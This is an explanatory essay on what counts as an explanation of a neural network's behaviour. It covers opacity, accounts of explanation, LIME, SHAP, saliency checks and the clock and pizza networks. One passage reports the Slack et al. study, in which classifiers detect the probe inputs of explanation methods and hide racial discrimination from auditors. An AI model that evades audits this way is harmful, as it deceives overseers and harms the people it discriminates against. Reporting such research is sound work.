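# What counts as a valid explanation of a neural network's behaviour, and the role of internal representations

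## Why is a neural network called opaque when every number in it is known?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long series of additions and multiplications. A training procedure uses examples to set the numbers that govern these calculations, rather than a programmer writing them. These networks classify medical scans, translate, write software and score loan applications. Many of the engineers who build them call them black boxes, even though they can inspect every number the networks contain.

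The complaint that neural networks are opaque has led to a field of computer science, explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for making such systems understandable. It has also led to a philosophical literature on what an explanation of a network would have to be. Much of the disagreement in both is about whether an explanation in human terms has to describe what a network represents internally, or whether it is enough to describe its inputs and outputs, the reasons that appear in the text it produces, or the course of its training.

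### Units, layers and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear function, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a unit with inputs 0.8 and 0.3, weights 1.5 and −2.0, and a bias of 0.1. The sum is

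1.5 × 0.8 + (−2.0) × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7,

and since 0.7 is positive the unit produces 0.7. That number is the unit's activation for this input. If the second input rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the sum falls to −0.5 and the activation is zero.

Designers arrange a network's units in layers. The first layer processes the input, each later layer processes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector. The layers between the first and the last are called hidden layers because their activations are not part of the output, although they can still be inspected. A network with many hidden layers is called a deep neural network, and a single run from input to output is called a forward pass.

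Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. The procedure runs an example through the network, measures the error of the output, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the unit above, which produced 0.7, should have produced 1.0. Its squared error is 0.09, and the slope of that error with respect to the first weight is 2 × (0.7 − 1.0) × 0.8 = −0.48. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 1.548. The same rule moves the second weight to −1.982 and the bias to 0.16, and the unit now produces about 0.80. Real training repeats this step over small batches of examples, for millions or billions of weights. The designers choose the architecture, the examples and the learning rule, but, as Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019),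 they do not wholly determine how the finished system solves its problem.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog". Anyone who has the weights and the pixels can redo the calculation and get the same label, but the result is a record of several million multiplications. People who ask why the network chose that label want to know whether the ears or the grass behind the animal mattered, and whether a drawing of the same dog would get the same label, and the record doesn't make this clear. In the recorded talk *Neural Networks and Explanatory Opacity*, McNeill (2020) contrasted this puzzle with neuroscience, where many people take an explanation to be a description of the mechanism beneath a phenomenon. A network's designers have complete access to its mechanism, training data and training algorithm, so by that standard they should have everything they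 need to explain its behaviour.

A system is opaque when people can inspect its parts but cannot explain its behaviour. The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* compares a network to a gas, where knowing the lowest level is not enough to understand how the gas behaves. The post still objects to the word "opaque", citing a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin as a real advance in the theory of how networks work. Such a theory may do for networks in general what the gas laws did for gases, but it would probably not explain why a particular trained network gave a particular photograph the label it did.

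*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its training data led to its weights. A doctor can justify a diagnosis with either kind of explanation, by pointing to a patch on the x-ray or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

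To find the source of each kind of opacity, Søgaard takes models that people find transparent and adds one suspect property at a time. A small decision tree, which is a nested series of if-then questions, is already nonlinear, and it stays readable when the questions concern continuous quantities such as height and age. So neither nonlinearity nor continuity is enough to make a model opaque. But nobody can follow a tree with a million branches, so size is sufficient for inference-opacity. Training-opacity comes from learning on small batches whose order affects the result. Even a network with two weights would have it, because thousands or millions of examples have adjusted each weight in an order that nobody recorded. Søgaard grants that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, and the test relies on shared intuitions about which small models are transparent.

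Some philosophers give a more contested reason, that networks are opaque because their hidden units have no inherent meaning. Søgaard replies that compound variables are ordinary in science. Mass is volume times density, for example, and using mass in a decision tree doesn't make the tree opaque. But this reply works only when someone already knows which compound the variable represents, and hidden units are unlabelled. Knoks and Raleigh identify this difficulty in their survey of the debate, *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*. Scientists who simplify a physical process know what they have left out, whereas people who simplify a trained network have no independent understanding of it and so cannot tell when the omitted part will matter.

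These accounts of opacity imply different solutions. If networks are opaque only because they are large, a short enough approximation would solve the problem, whatever terms it used. If they are opaque because nobody knows what the intermediate numbers stand for, a short description that left those numbers unexplained would help very little.

### What there is to explain, and who asks

"Why did it do that?" can be a question about several different things. When a network scores loan applicants for risk, a refused applicant wants an explanation of one output. A regulator may be more interested in a pattern, such as whether applicants born abroad tend to get worse scores. The bank may wonder why a network trained on past borrowers also predicts well for people who weren't in its training data. And when a dependable customer gets a terrible score, the engineers need to explain the failure.

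Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, draws the line between a single prediction and the whole function that a trained network computes, and he observes that most philosophical theories of explanation deal only with single facts or events. Success on new data is different again, because it depends on the world as well as the network. Knoks and Raleigh contrast standardised scans of one organ, where future inputs will probably resemble past ones, with settings where inputs vary far more. Success and failure can also share an explanation. In a well-known story, which Zednik retells as probably apocryphal, a network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks by the weather, since the friendly ones had all posed in sunshine. Its correct labels on the collected photographs and its errors on a cloudy battlefield would have had one source. (Using a network to explain the world, say to learn what makes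 a mole malignant, is a separate project that the literature often mixes in with explaining the network.)

People also differ in what they need to know. Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's analysis, in which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements relevant to explaining it. A list of weights may be relevant to an engineer but useless to an applicant. Zednik sorts these needs using the three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 to study any information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system does and why that suits its surroundings, the algorithmic level concerns the steps it follows, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

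| Marr's level | Question | An answer for the loan system | Who mostly asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it do? | Which risk value goes with which entries for income, birth date and address | Bank tellers who operate it |
| Computational | Why does it do that? | Which facts about borrowers, and which regularity among them, the risk value tracks | Staff who decide on loans, auditors, applicants, past customers whose data went into training |
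| Algorithmic | How does it do it? | The intermediate states and steps between entries and risk value | Developers |
| Implementational | Where does it happen? | The hardware that stores and processes the data | Developers, and sometimes people worried about which country's law applies |

Under this scheme, many people never need to examine the system's internals. Zednik describes them as "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned and now operates, while how-questions and where-questions require "looking inside". He reads the European Union's data protection regulation similarly, suggesting that an applicant may be entitled to learn which factors counted against her, but not how the system calculates with them. Lawyers disagree about what that right entails.

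The philosopher Juan Durán objects to letting the audience decide what counts as an explanation, and Knoks and Raleigh, who report his position, agree with him on this point. He argues that people's different needs for information affect how to give an explanation, but not what makes something an explanation. Zednik's own example of the auditor shows why this matters. The auditor has to determine whether the system discriminates by linking a foreign birthplace to high risk. A regularity between birthplaces and scores is some evidence that it does, but the same regularity could arise if the system relied on income and income differed between the groups. The auditor's why-question is partly about what the system uses, and it is not obvious that looking out can answer it.

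### Accounts of explanation

Carl Hempel, whose account is the oldest in this dispute, held that to explain an event is to deduce a statement of it from general laws and particular conditions or, in a weaker version, to show that statistical laws made it highly probable. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that neural networks already fit this account. In an image classifier, the weights and architecture serve as the laws, the pixel values are the particular conditions, and the classification follows by deduction. The resulting explanation is unwieldy, but they hold that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is.

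Páez rejects the transfer because Hempel required laws to be general, and a list of weights is a long conjunction of particular facts about one artefact. He also rejects the statistical version, because saying that a reliable cat classifier will very probably recognise a cat only repeats that it is reliable. Both points seem right. Páez makes a much weaker claim when he says that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, and so nobody can know such an explanation to be true. He argues this because many different settings of the weights would predict equally well, so the training data do not single one out. But a person who has the file can read the weights without inferring them from the data. Søgaard notes that every computation in a forward pass is explicit and could in theory be printed out. Páez's claim does fit outsiders, who can only send inputs to a company's system and read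 the outputs.

In other accounts, to explain something is to describe its causes. Wesley Salmon held that an explanation shows how an event fits into a web of physical processes and interactions. Later mechanists held that it describes the parts and activities whose organisation regularly produces the phenomenon. Páez argues that these accounts do not fit neural networks, because a network is a mathematical structure in which nothing physical passes from unit to unit, and because nobody could match the causal processes in the chips to the steps of the calculation.

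The objection is much weaker if we accept James Woodward's proposal that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. An engineer can overwrite an activation during a run and see whether the output changes. Páez himself finds this kind of account more natural for machine learning, though he thinks it has problems too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say that one of the main virtues of a mechanistic explanation is that it supports intervention, and that the search for internal mechanisms is what distinguishes mechanistic interpretability. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also uses the mechanists' work as a guide to explaining AI systems.

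Páez would rather speak of understanding than of explanation, and he measures understanding by what a person can do. Someone who understands a system can tell what would have happened if things had been different, and can repair the system, improve it or even game it. The aids that help someone reach this understanding vary from person to person. Páez does not require strict truth, because a simplified substitute for a network is always inaccurate somewhere. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be the original model itself.

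If explanations may be inexact, we need to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful when it matches how the network produced the behaviour, and plausible when people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "Your income was too low" is a plausible reason for refusing a loan, but an unfaithful one if the score depended on the applicant's address. Boris Babic and colleagues, whose criticism of explainable AI in medicine Knoks and Raleigh summarise, use the term "ersatz understanding" for cases where an explanation leaves people with a false impression that they understand the system better. The full list of weights is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it isn't plausible, because people can't follow it well enough to be convinced.

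Søgaard compares the trade-off between these extremes to the one in summarising a long novel, where a shorter summary has to abstract further from the text and is more likely to misstate it. Some methods can remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but a network of a million weights would still have 50,000 left, far too many for anyone to hold in mind.

### Vehicle, content and two senses of "representation"

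An explanation could be shorter and still accurate if it described the network's intermediate activity by what it is about. Zednik imagines that the loan system has learned a category close to "foolhardy", and that an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme gets a high risk score because they fall into it. One sentence about that category would then replace a lot of arithmetic. That sentence would be a claim about what the network represents, and "represents" needs to be defined carefully.

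Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activations in an intermediate layer a representation. Every network has representations in this loose sense, so saying that a network has them explains nothing. Williams and colleagues use the stricter sense that is usual in philosophy, in which a representation is a component inside a system whose function is to encode information about something outside it and so to drive appropriate behaviour. In a neural network, this is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the network uses because it carries that information. A claim that a layer represents the brightness of a photograph in this sense would be false if the layer's activations varied with brightness but later layers made no use of the variation. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) also cautions about a relational sense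 of the word, which covers anything that represents something else, and separates it from the functional sense that applies to activation patterns in networks and brains.

In the strict sense, a representation has a vehicle, which is the pattern of activity that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. Researchers blur the two when they use "feature" both for a property, such as "has fur", and for the direction in a layer's activations that represents it. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a network that separates pictures of animals from pictures of inanimate objects. Which properties the network relies on, such as fur, scales or feathers, is a question about content. Where in the network the information about fur is, and whether it appears in an earlier layer than the information about limbs, is a question about vehicles.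 A researcher can answer either question correctly and get the other wrong.

A researcher can describe a network's internal activity without saying what it represents. Zednik reports that cognitive scientists often describe the steps of a process in purely mathematical terms, and that some of them think a representational reading adds nothing when the mathematical description already supports prediction and intervention. An engineer could likewise treat "foolhardy" as an unnamed intermediate quantity with known causes and effects. An explanation of a network's behaviour may have to include its internal activity, but whether it must also specify what that activity represents is a separate question.

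## What can be explained from inputs and outputs alone?

Someone who can send inputs to a trained model and read its outputs can learn a lot about it without seeing its activations. Several of the most popular methods in explainable AI need only this access. They are post-hoc methods, meaning that a separate procedure explains the model after it has been trained. They suit people who have no access to the weights, and the same procedure works on a neural network, a decision tree or any other program that turns inputs into outputs.

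### Three ways of varying the input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Suppose a classifier has labelled a newsgroup post "atheism". The procedure first splits the post into parts that a person can recognise, here its words. It then makes many copies with random words deleted, runs the classifier on every copy, and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally it fits a linear model g to the classifier f by minimising

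Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the copies z, with a limit on how many words g may use. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A word with a large positive coefficient counts in favour of the label, and a word with a negative one counts against it. For photographs, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and greying out a patch counts as deleting it.

Inputs and outputs alone can be enough to reveal a fault in a model. One classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on data held back from training. LIME, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, showed that the classifier gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

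LIME's inventors also described its limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone is a property of the whole image. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no straight line will fit it, though the user can measure how bad the fit is. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that randomly sampling the copies increases the explanation's uncertainty.

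Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The idea is to start from a baseline in which every input is missing, add the inputs one at a time, and record how much the output changes when input i arrives. Since the change depends on which inputs are already there, the method averages over every possible order of arrival. For a model with M inputs, the value of input i is

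φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that these are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof does not specify what "missing" means. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so SHAP averages the model's output over values the missing input might have had. The usual shortcuts treat the inputs as independent, so SHAP may test a loan model on implausible applicants,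 such as a schoolchild with a banker's salary. Exact calculation is also slow, because 30 inputs have more than a billion combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Kernel SHAP, a faster approximation, is LIME's regression with different weights.

A counterfactual explanation names some variables and their values, and states which other values would have led to a different result if everything else had stayed the same. It doesn't need a stand-in model or a set of scores. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which requires a measure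 of distance. Several changes may be worth reporting, since an applicant can sometimes raise her income but can't become younger. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argue that none of these aims depends on explaining the system's internal logic.

These methods experiment on the model, so they can reveal more than correlations in its past inputs and outputs. The auditor in Zednik's loan example could resubmit an application with only the birthplace changed. If the score changes, the birthplace entry affects it.

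### Saliency maps

A saliency map shades each pixel of an image according to how strongly a small change in that pixel would alter the output. The calculation resembles the one in training, except that it finds the slope of the output with respect to each input rather than the slope of the error with respect to each weight. For the function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slopes are simply w₁ and w₂. In a deep network the calculation runs backwards through every layer, so it requires access to the internals. The finished map still mentions only pixels. An outsider who could nudge the pixels one at a time would arrive at nearly the same picture, because the slope is a property of the function that the network computes and not of the way it computes it. (Some variants no longer measure a slope at all. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values on the way back through the layers.)

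### Two networks with the same answers

A very small case shows what these methods can miss. Networks A and B each have two inputs, two hidden units and one output.

Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

Network B: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU is the rectified linear function. In A, the first unit adds the inputs and the second is active when their sum exceeds 1. In B, one unit is active when x₁ is larger and the other when x₂ is larger, so the output is the absolute difference between the inputs.

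| Input (x₁, x₂) | A: h₁, h₂ | A: output | B: h₁, h₂ | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

For inputs of 0 and 1, both networks output 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Shapley values for the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, average the effect of switching each input on first or second. Switching x₁ on first raises the output from 0 to 1, while switching it on second lowers the output from 1 to 0. In both networks, the Shapley value of x₁ is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and by symmetry x₂ also gets 0.

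LIME gives a different answer, but again the same one for A and B. If the copies with no, one and two inputs removed have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the best-fitting linear model gives each input a coefficient of −1/3. The model fits badly, predicting about 0.22 with both inputs on and 0.89 with both off, when the true output is 0 in both cases. A counterfactual explanation works better. It says that the output would have been 1 if either input alone had been off, which is also true of both networks. Any method that uses only the outputs for inputs of 0 and 1 gets the same data from A and B, so it has to explain them identically.

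At (0.5, 0.5), A gives 1 and B gives 0, a difference that no test on zeros and ones could show. Testing that point reveals the difference, and the Shapley values there also differ, at 0.5 for each input in A and 0 for each in B. The failure therefore comes from the choice of test points. It is easy to test more points when there are only two inputs, but nobody can test every possible photograph.

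### Larger networks that behave alike

The same thing may happen in networks that nobody designed to illustrate it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to add whole numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 2 gives 1. In many of these networks, the vectors for the numbers come to lie on circles, like the hours on a clock face. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found networks that add the angles of the two numbers, just as adding three hours to ten o'clock gives one o'clock. This "clock" algorithm requires multiplication, which a transformer can do through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes.

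When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, they found an algorithm they called the "pizza". The network averages the two points and determines which slice of the circle contains the midpoint. On a clock face, 10 and 3 add up to 1, as do 9 and 4, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on one line through the centre. The algorithm needs only absolute values in place of multiplication. It fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre, so the network uses several circles with different spacings. A pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the full network got all of them right.

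The clock network also got every sum right, so telling the two networks apart requires looking at the scores behind their answers. In the pizza network, the correct answer's score depended heavily on how far apart the two numbers were. On a measure that is 0 when this distance explains all the variation in that score, the value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Whether two networks "behave alike" therefore depends on whether one compares only their chosen answers or all their scores.

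Researchers now disagree about whether clock and pizza are two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat them as two low-level versions of one abstract procedure, in which each group of units narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates and the groups together single out one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had published. They looked at whole groups of units instead of single ones and found the same flat disc of activity in both networks, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in each. Statistics from 703 trained networks were consistent with this, and the clock pattern as originally described did not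 appear. Only a design that places the two input vectors side by side produced a different shape, a torus, and the disc is a projection of that torus. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still presents clock and pizza as separate solutions, but also mentions the unifying account.

The pair is therefore a weaker example of different internals than it seemed in 2023. It still shows that the answers can do little to help settle such a dispute, since both sides agree that every answer is correct.

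*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a more striking pair of networks. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its entire behaviour on that grid. The first network draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking favourites from 15 at a time, with no target in mind. Kumar's group converted it to a standard layered form, then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks' pictures are effectively identical.

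Each hidden unit also produces a value at every pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the intermediate pictures are a patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers. Changing one weight in the evolved network widened the mouth and changing another made the skull wink, while changing single weights in the trained network mostly smeared the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled, because it computes in separate pieces what one piece could have done, and the pieces interfere with each other.

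The contrast between the two networks also appeared in combinations of units, and when many weights were changed at once in random directions. These tests addressed the possibility that the trained network has the same order, but not in single units. It is much less certain whether the contrast extends to large models. The main comparison concerns one picture, with two more in an appendix. Part of the case for language models is that GPT-3, released in 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong. This evidence comes from outputs, and the skull example implies that outputs are poor evidence of what is inside a network.

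*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. If the question is why a certain pixel is white, the same input-output explanation may be enough for both skull networks. But if an engineer wants to know what further training will do to the picture, or why a small change to the weights ruined it, each network needs a different explanation.

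### How the methods fare when tested

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows the correct one, so Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, looked for a minimum requirement. A trained network's weights hold what it has learned, so a saliency map that explains its behaviour should change when the weights do. They replaced the weights with random ones, either all at once, layer by layer from the output backwards, or in one layer only, and compared the maps before and after. A second test compared a network trained on the real labels with one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, guided backpropagation and the related method Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps depended on neither the weights nor the training data. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the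 edges of the object, but it would do the same for an untrained network.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the experiment with eight methods. Methods that leave the backward calculation unaltered produced different maps when the weights were randomised. One of these methods, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The rank correlation between its old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, and stayed there.

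*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises the checks, arguing that their outcome depends on the task. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit. The experimenters trained one network to label the shape and another to label the digit, so they knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version. Guided backpropagation's failure in the original test may therefore be due to a feature of ordinary photographs, in which the object that matters is often the only one with strong edges.

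Passing the weight test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after changing the weights, and inferred that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. That inference doesn't follow, because a map that shaded pixels by some irrelevant function of the weights would also pass.

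LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, which comes from their reliance on artificial inputs. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited it by building classifiers that first detected whether an input was a real record or one of the altered copies that explanation methods generate. The classifiers discriminated by race on real records, such as those of criminal defendants, but switched to a harmless rule on the altered copies. Because LIME and SHAP mostly tested the harmless rule, they largely failed to reveal the discrimination. A bank could deceive an auditor in the same way. LIME's measure of fit would be little help to the auditor, because it compares its stand-in with the classifier on those same altered copies.

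In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution scores can be uninformative even when nobody is cheating. For methods such as SHAP, whose scores must add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, there are networks for which the scores are no better than guessing at how the output would respond to a change in an input. Networks A and B illustrate the problem. At (1, 1), both inputs have a Shapley value of 0 in both networks, yet raising x₁ to 1.1 lowers A's output to −0.1 and raises B's to 0.1. A person who had only the scores could not tell which way the output would go, though in this case running the network at 1.1 would show it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises the result more strongly, as showing that many popular post-hoc methods do no better than random attribution. It also reports that Bilodeau's group found methods designed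 for one specific task to be more reliable than general-purpose ones.

### Is an approximate explanation still an explanation?

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends LIME and similar methods against what he calls the rationalization objection. According to this objection, LIME offers a made-up reason and what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", because its linear model does not compute the same function as the network and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, yet students still learn from it why objects fall. Scientists often use models that deliberately misrepresent their targets, and understanding comes in degrees. On the account Fleisher adopts, understanding why something happened means grasping and being able to use information about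 causal patterns, in Woodward's sense of what changes when one intervenes.

This reply seems right as far as inputs go. A LIME coefficient roughly describes how the output changes when a word is removed, and such a description can be true enough to act on. But an idealisation helps only if its users have some idea where it fails, and as Knoks and Raleigh pointed out, people who simplify a trained network usually don't. Physicists know that Newton's laws go wrong near the speed of light, whereas LIME's user knows only how well the line fitted artificial copies of the input. The defence also doesn't support any conclusion about the steps inside the network, since LIME would return the same line for A and for B. Fleisher adds that when people are owed a justification, the reason they receive has to be the one that drove the decision.

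Oh makes the need for limits explicit with the term "bounded factivity", which means truth within stated and tested simplifications. He does not defend methods that perform no better than random attribution. He also compares post-hoc explanations with those of human experts, who often judge well and reconstruct their reasons afterwards. He focuses on science, where researchers might use an explanation of a network trained on patient data to hypothesise that a protein matters in a disease, then test this in the laboratory. The explanation's faithfulness to the network matters little there, because the hypothesis is tested separately. It matters more to auditors and engineers, who want to understand the network itself.

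For networks A and B, whether an input-output explanation is valid depends on the range of inputs tested and how the explanation will be used. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is on" is a true, complete and very short explanation of network A if its inputs are always zeros and ones. It doesn't cover (0.5, 0.5), where the two networks differ. Someone who had learned from the hidden units that A adds its inputs and B compares them would have predicted that difference.

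## Can a network be explained by its reasons, as people are, without looking inside?

"She took an umbrella because she thought it would rain" explains what someone did by giving her reason. It doesn't mention her brain, and it doesn't score each thing she saw, as LIME would. People have explained one another this way for thousands of years without knowing about neurons. If explanations by reasons also work for neural networks, perhaps nobody needs to examine a network's activations to explain what it does.

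### Starting from what a model can do

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold the boldest version of this view. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT and similar language models, which are networks trained to continue text, are full linguistic and cognitive agents with beliefs, goals and plans. They leave aside whether the models are conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats Cappelen and Dever as an exception, because most people in the debate argue about one mental capacity at a time.

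Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that the model understands questions and answers them. It answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and if someone points out that it has named the wrong author for a book, it acknowledges the mistake and corrects it. Their other premise is that mental features are connected. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. An agent that can choose actions to suit its goals can reason. Cappelen and Dever treat these connections as sensible inferences that strong contrary evidence could overturn, rather than as necessary truths.

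In one example, Cappelen and Dever ask Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, how many results are possible when four people run a race that ends with exactly one tie, between exactly two of them. There are 6 ways to pick the pair who tie, and 3! = 6 ways to order that pair and the other two runners, so the answer is 36. When Claude gives this answer without any working, a sceptic may object that it did not reason, because only linear algebra happened inside. Cappelen and Dever reply that a correct answer to a complex question is generally a sign of reasoning, and that we should assume Claude reasoned here unless we have evidence that it didn't.

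They don't think mechanistic interpretability can settle the matter because, on their view, finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the presence of a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain has a module for the rules of grammar but rarely uses it in conversation. She normally adapts remembered sentences using quick shortcuts, which the module checks and corrects when it is otherwise idle. They say she is still following the rules of grammar, although a scan of her brain while she spoke would find only the shortcuts. Other people could even replace the module by correcting her mistakes, so what makes it true that she follows a rule may lie outside her head.

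To show that it isn't sufficient, they describe a researcher who finds the image that activates a unit most strongly and sees a dog's snout in it. The researcher supplied the word "snout", and the pixels alone don't show that the network represents snouts. If a group of neurons shaped like Argentina fired whenever someone thought about Aristotle, we wouldn't conclude that she was thinking about Argentina.

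The snout example is a fair warning against naming units after pictures, but it concerns only one technique. Researchers searching for causal mechanisms, as Williams and colleagues describe, can also switch the unit off to see whether the network still recognises dogs. This test could show that the network relies on the unit, though perhaps not whether the unit stands for snouts or dark round patches.

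The grammar example has a different problem, which is that it doesn't explain why the speaker produced a particular sentence, though it may show that she follows the rules. If one of her shortcuts leads her to say something ungrammatical, the explanation is the shortcut rather than the rules. Likewise, an engineer can't explain why a network failed by citing the rules it usually follows.

### What the surroundings contribute

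In an earlier book, Cappelen and Dever (2021) asked what makes an AI system's output mean anything. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that rates a loan applicant as a high credit risk. They argue that opening up the network wouldn't reveal what makes this output about her and credit risk rather than only a number, just as opening someone's skull wouldn't reveal what their thoughts are about. They look instead to the system's training history and how people use its scores.

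This is a form of externalism, the view that the content of a thought depends partly on things outside the thinker. Hilary Putnam gave the standard example in 1975, imagining a distant planet where the clear liquid in the rivers isn't H₂O but someone just like you calls it "water". Your thoughts are about H₂O and hers are about the other liquid, even if nothing inside your heads accounts for the difference.

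David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agrees that externalism would make it harder to read an AI system's beliefs off its internals. He suggests that interpreters could also consider the system's environment, or settle for narrow content, the part that doesn't depend on the surroundings. With narrow content, they would write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", and the explanation would lose very little.

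Externalism gives good reason to think that a system's internals are not enough to determine what it represents, but much weaker reason to think that they are unnecessary. Two SmartCredit systems could have the same training data and the same role in the bank, so that "high risk" meant the same in both, while one relied mainly on income and the other on address. An applicant who asked why she had been refused would need a different answer depending on which system had assessed her. Training data and role would not distinguish the two systems, so the bank would have to experiment on them or look inside them to find the answer.

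### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's version of the idea depends less on whether machines have minds. He distinguished several strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance uses the purposes of its parts, as when someone consults a diagram of a chainsaw. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires.

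Following the electricity through a chess computer's chips would predict its next move exactly, but nobody could do it in time. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then look for the best moves. This won't always predict the exact move, but it usually narrows 20 or 30 legal moves to a few. Dennett calls anything we can usefully and extensively predict in this way an intentional system, and he thinks there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs.

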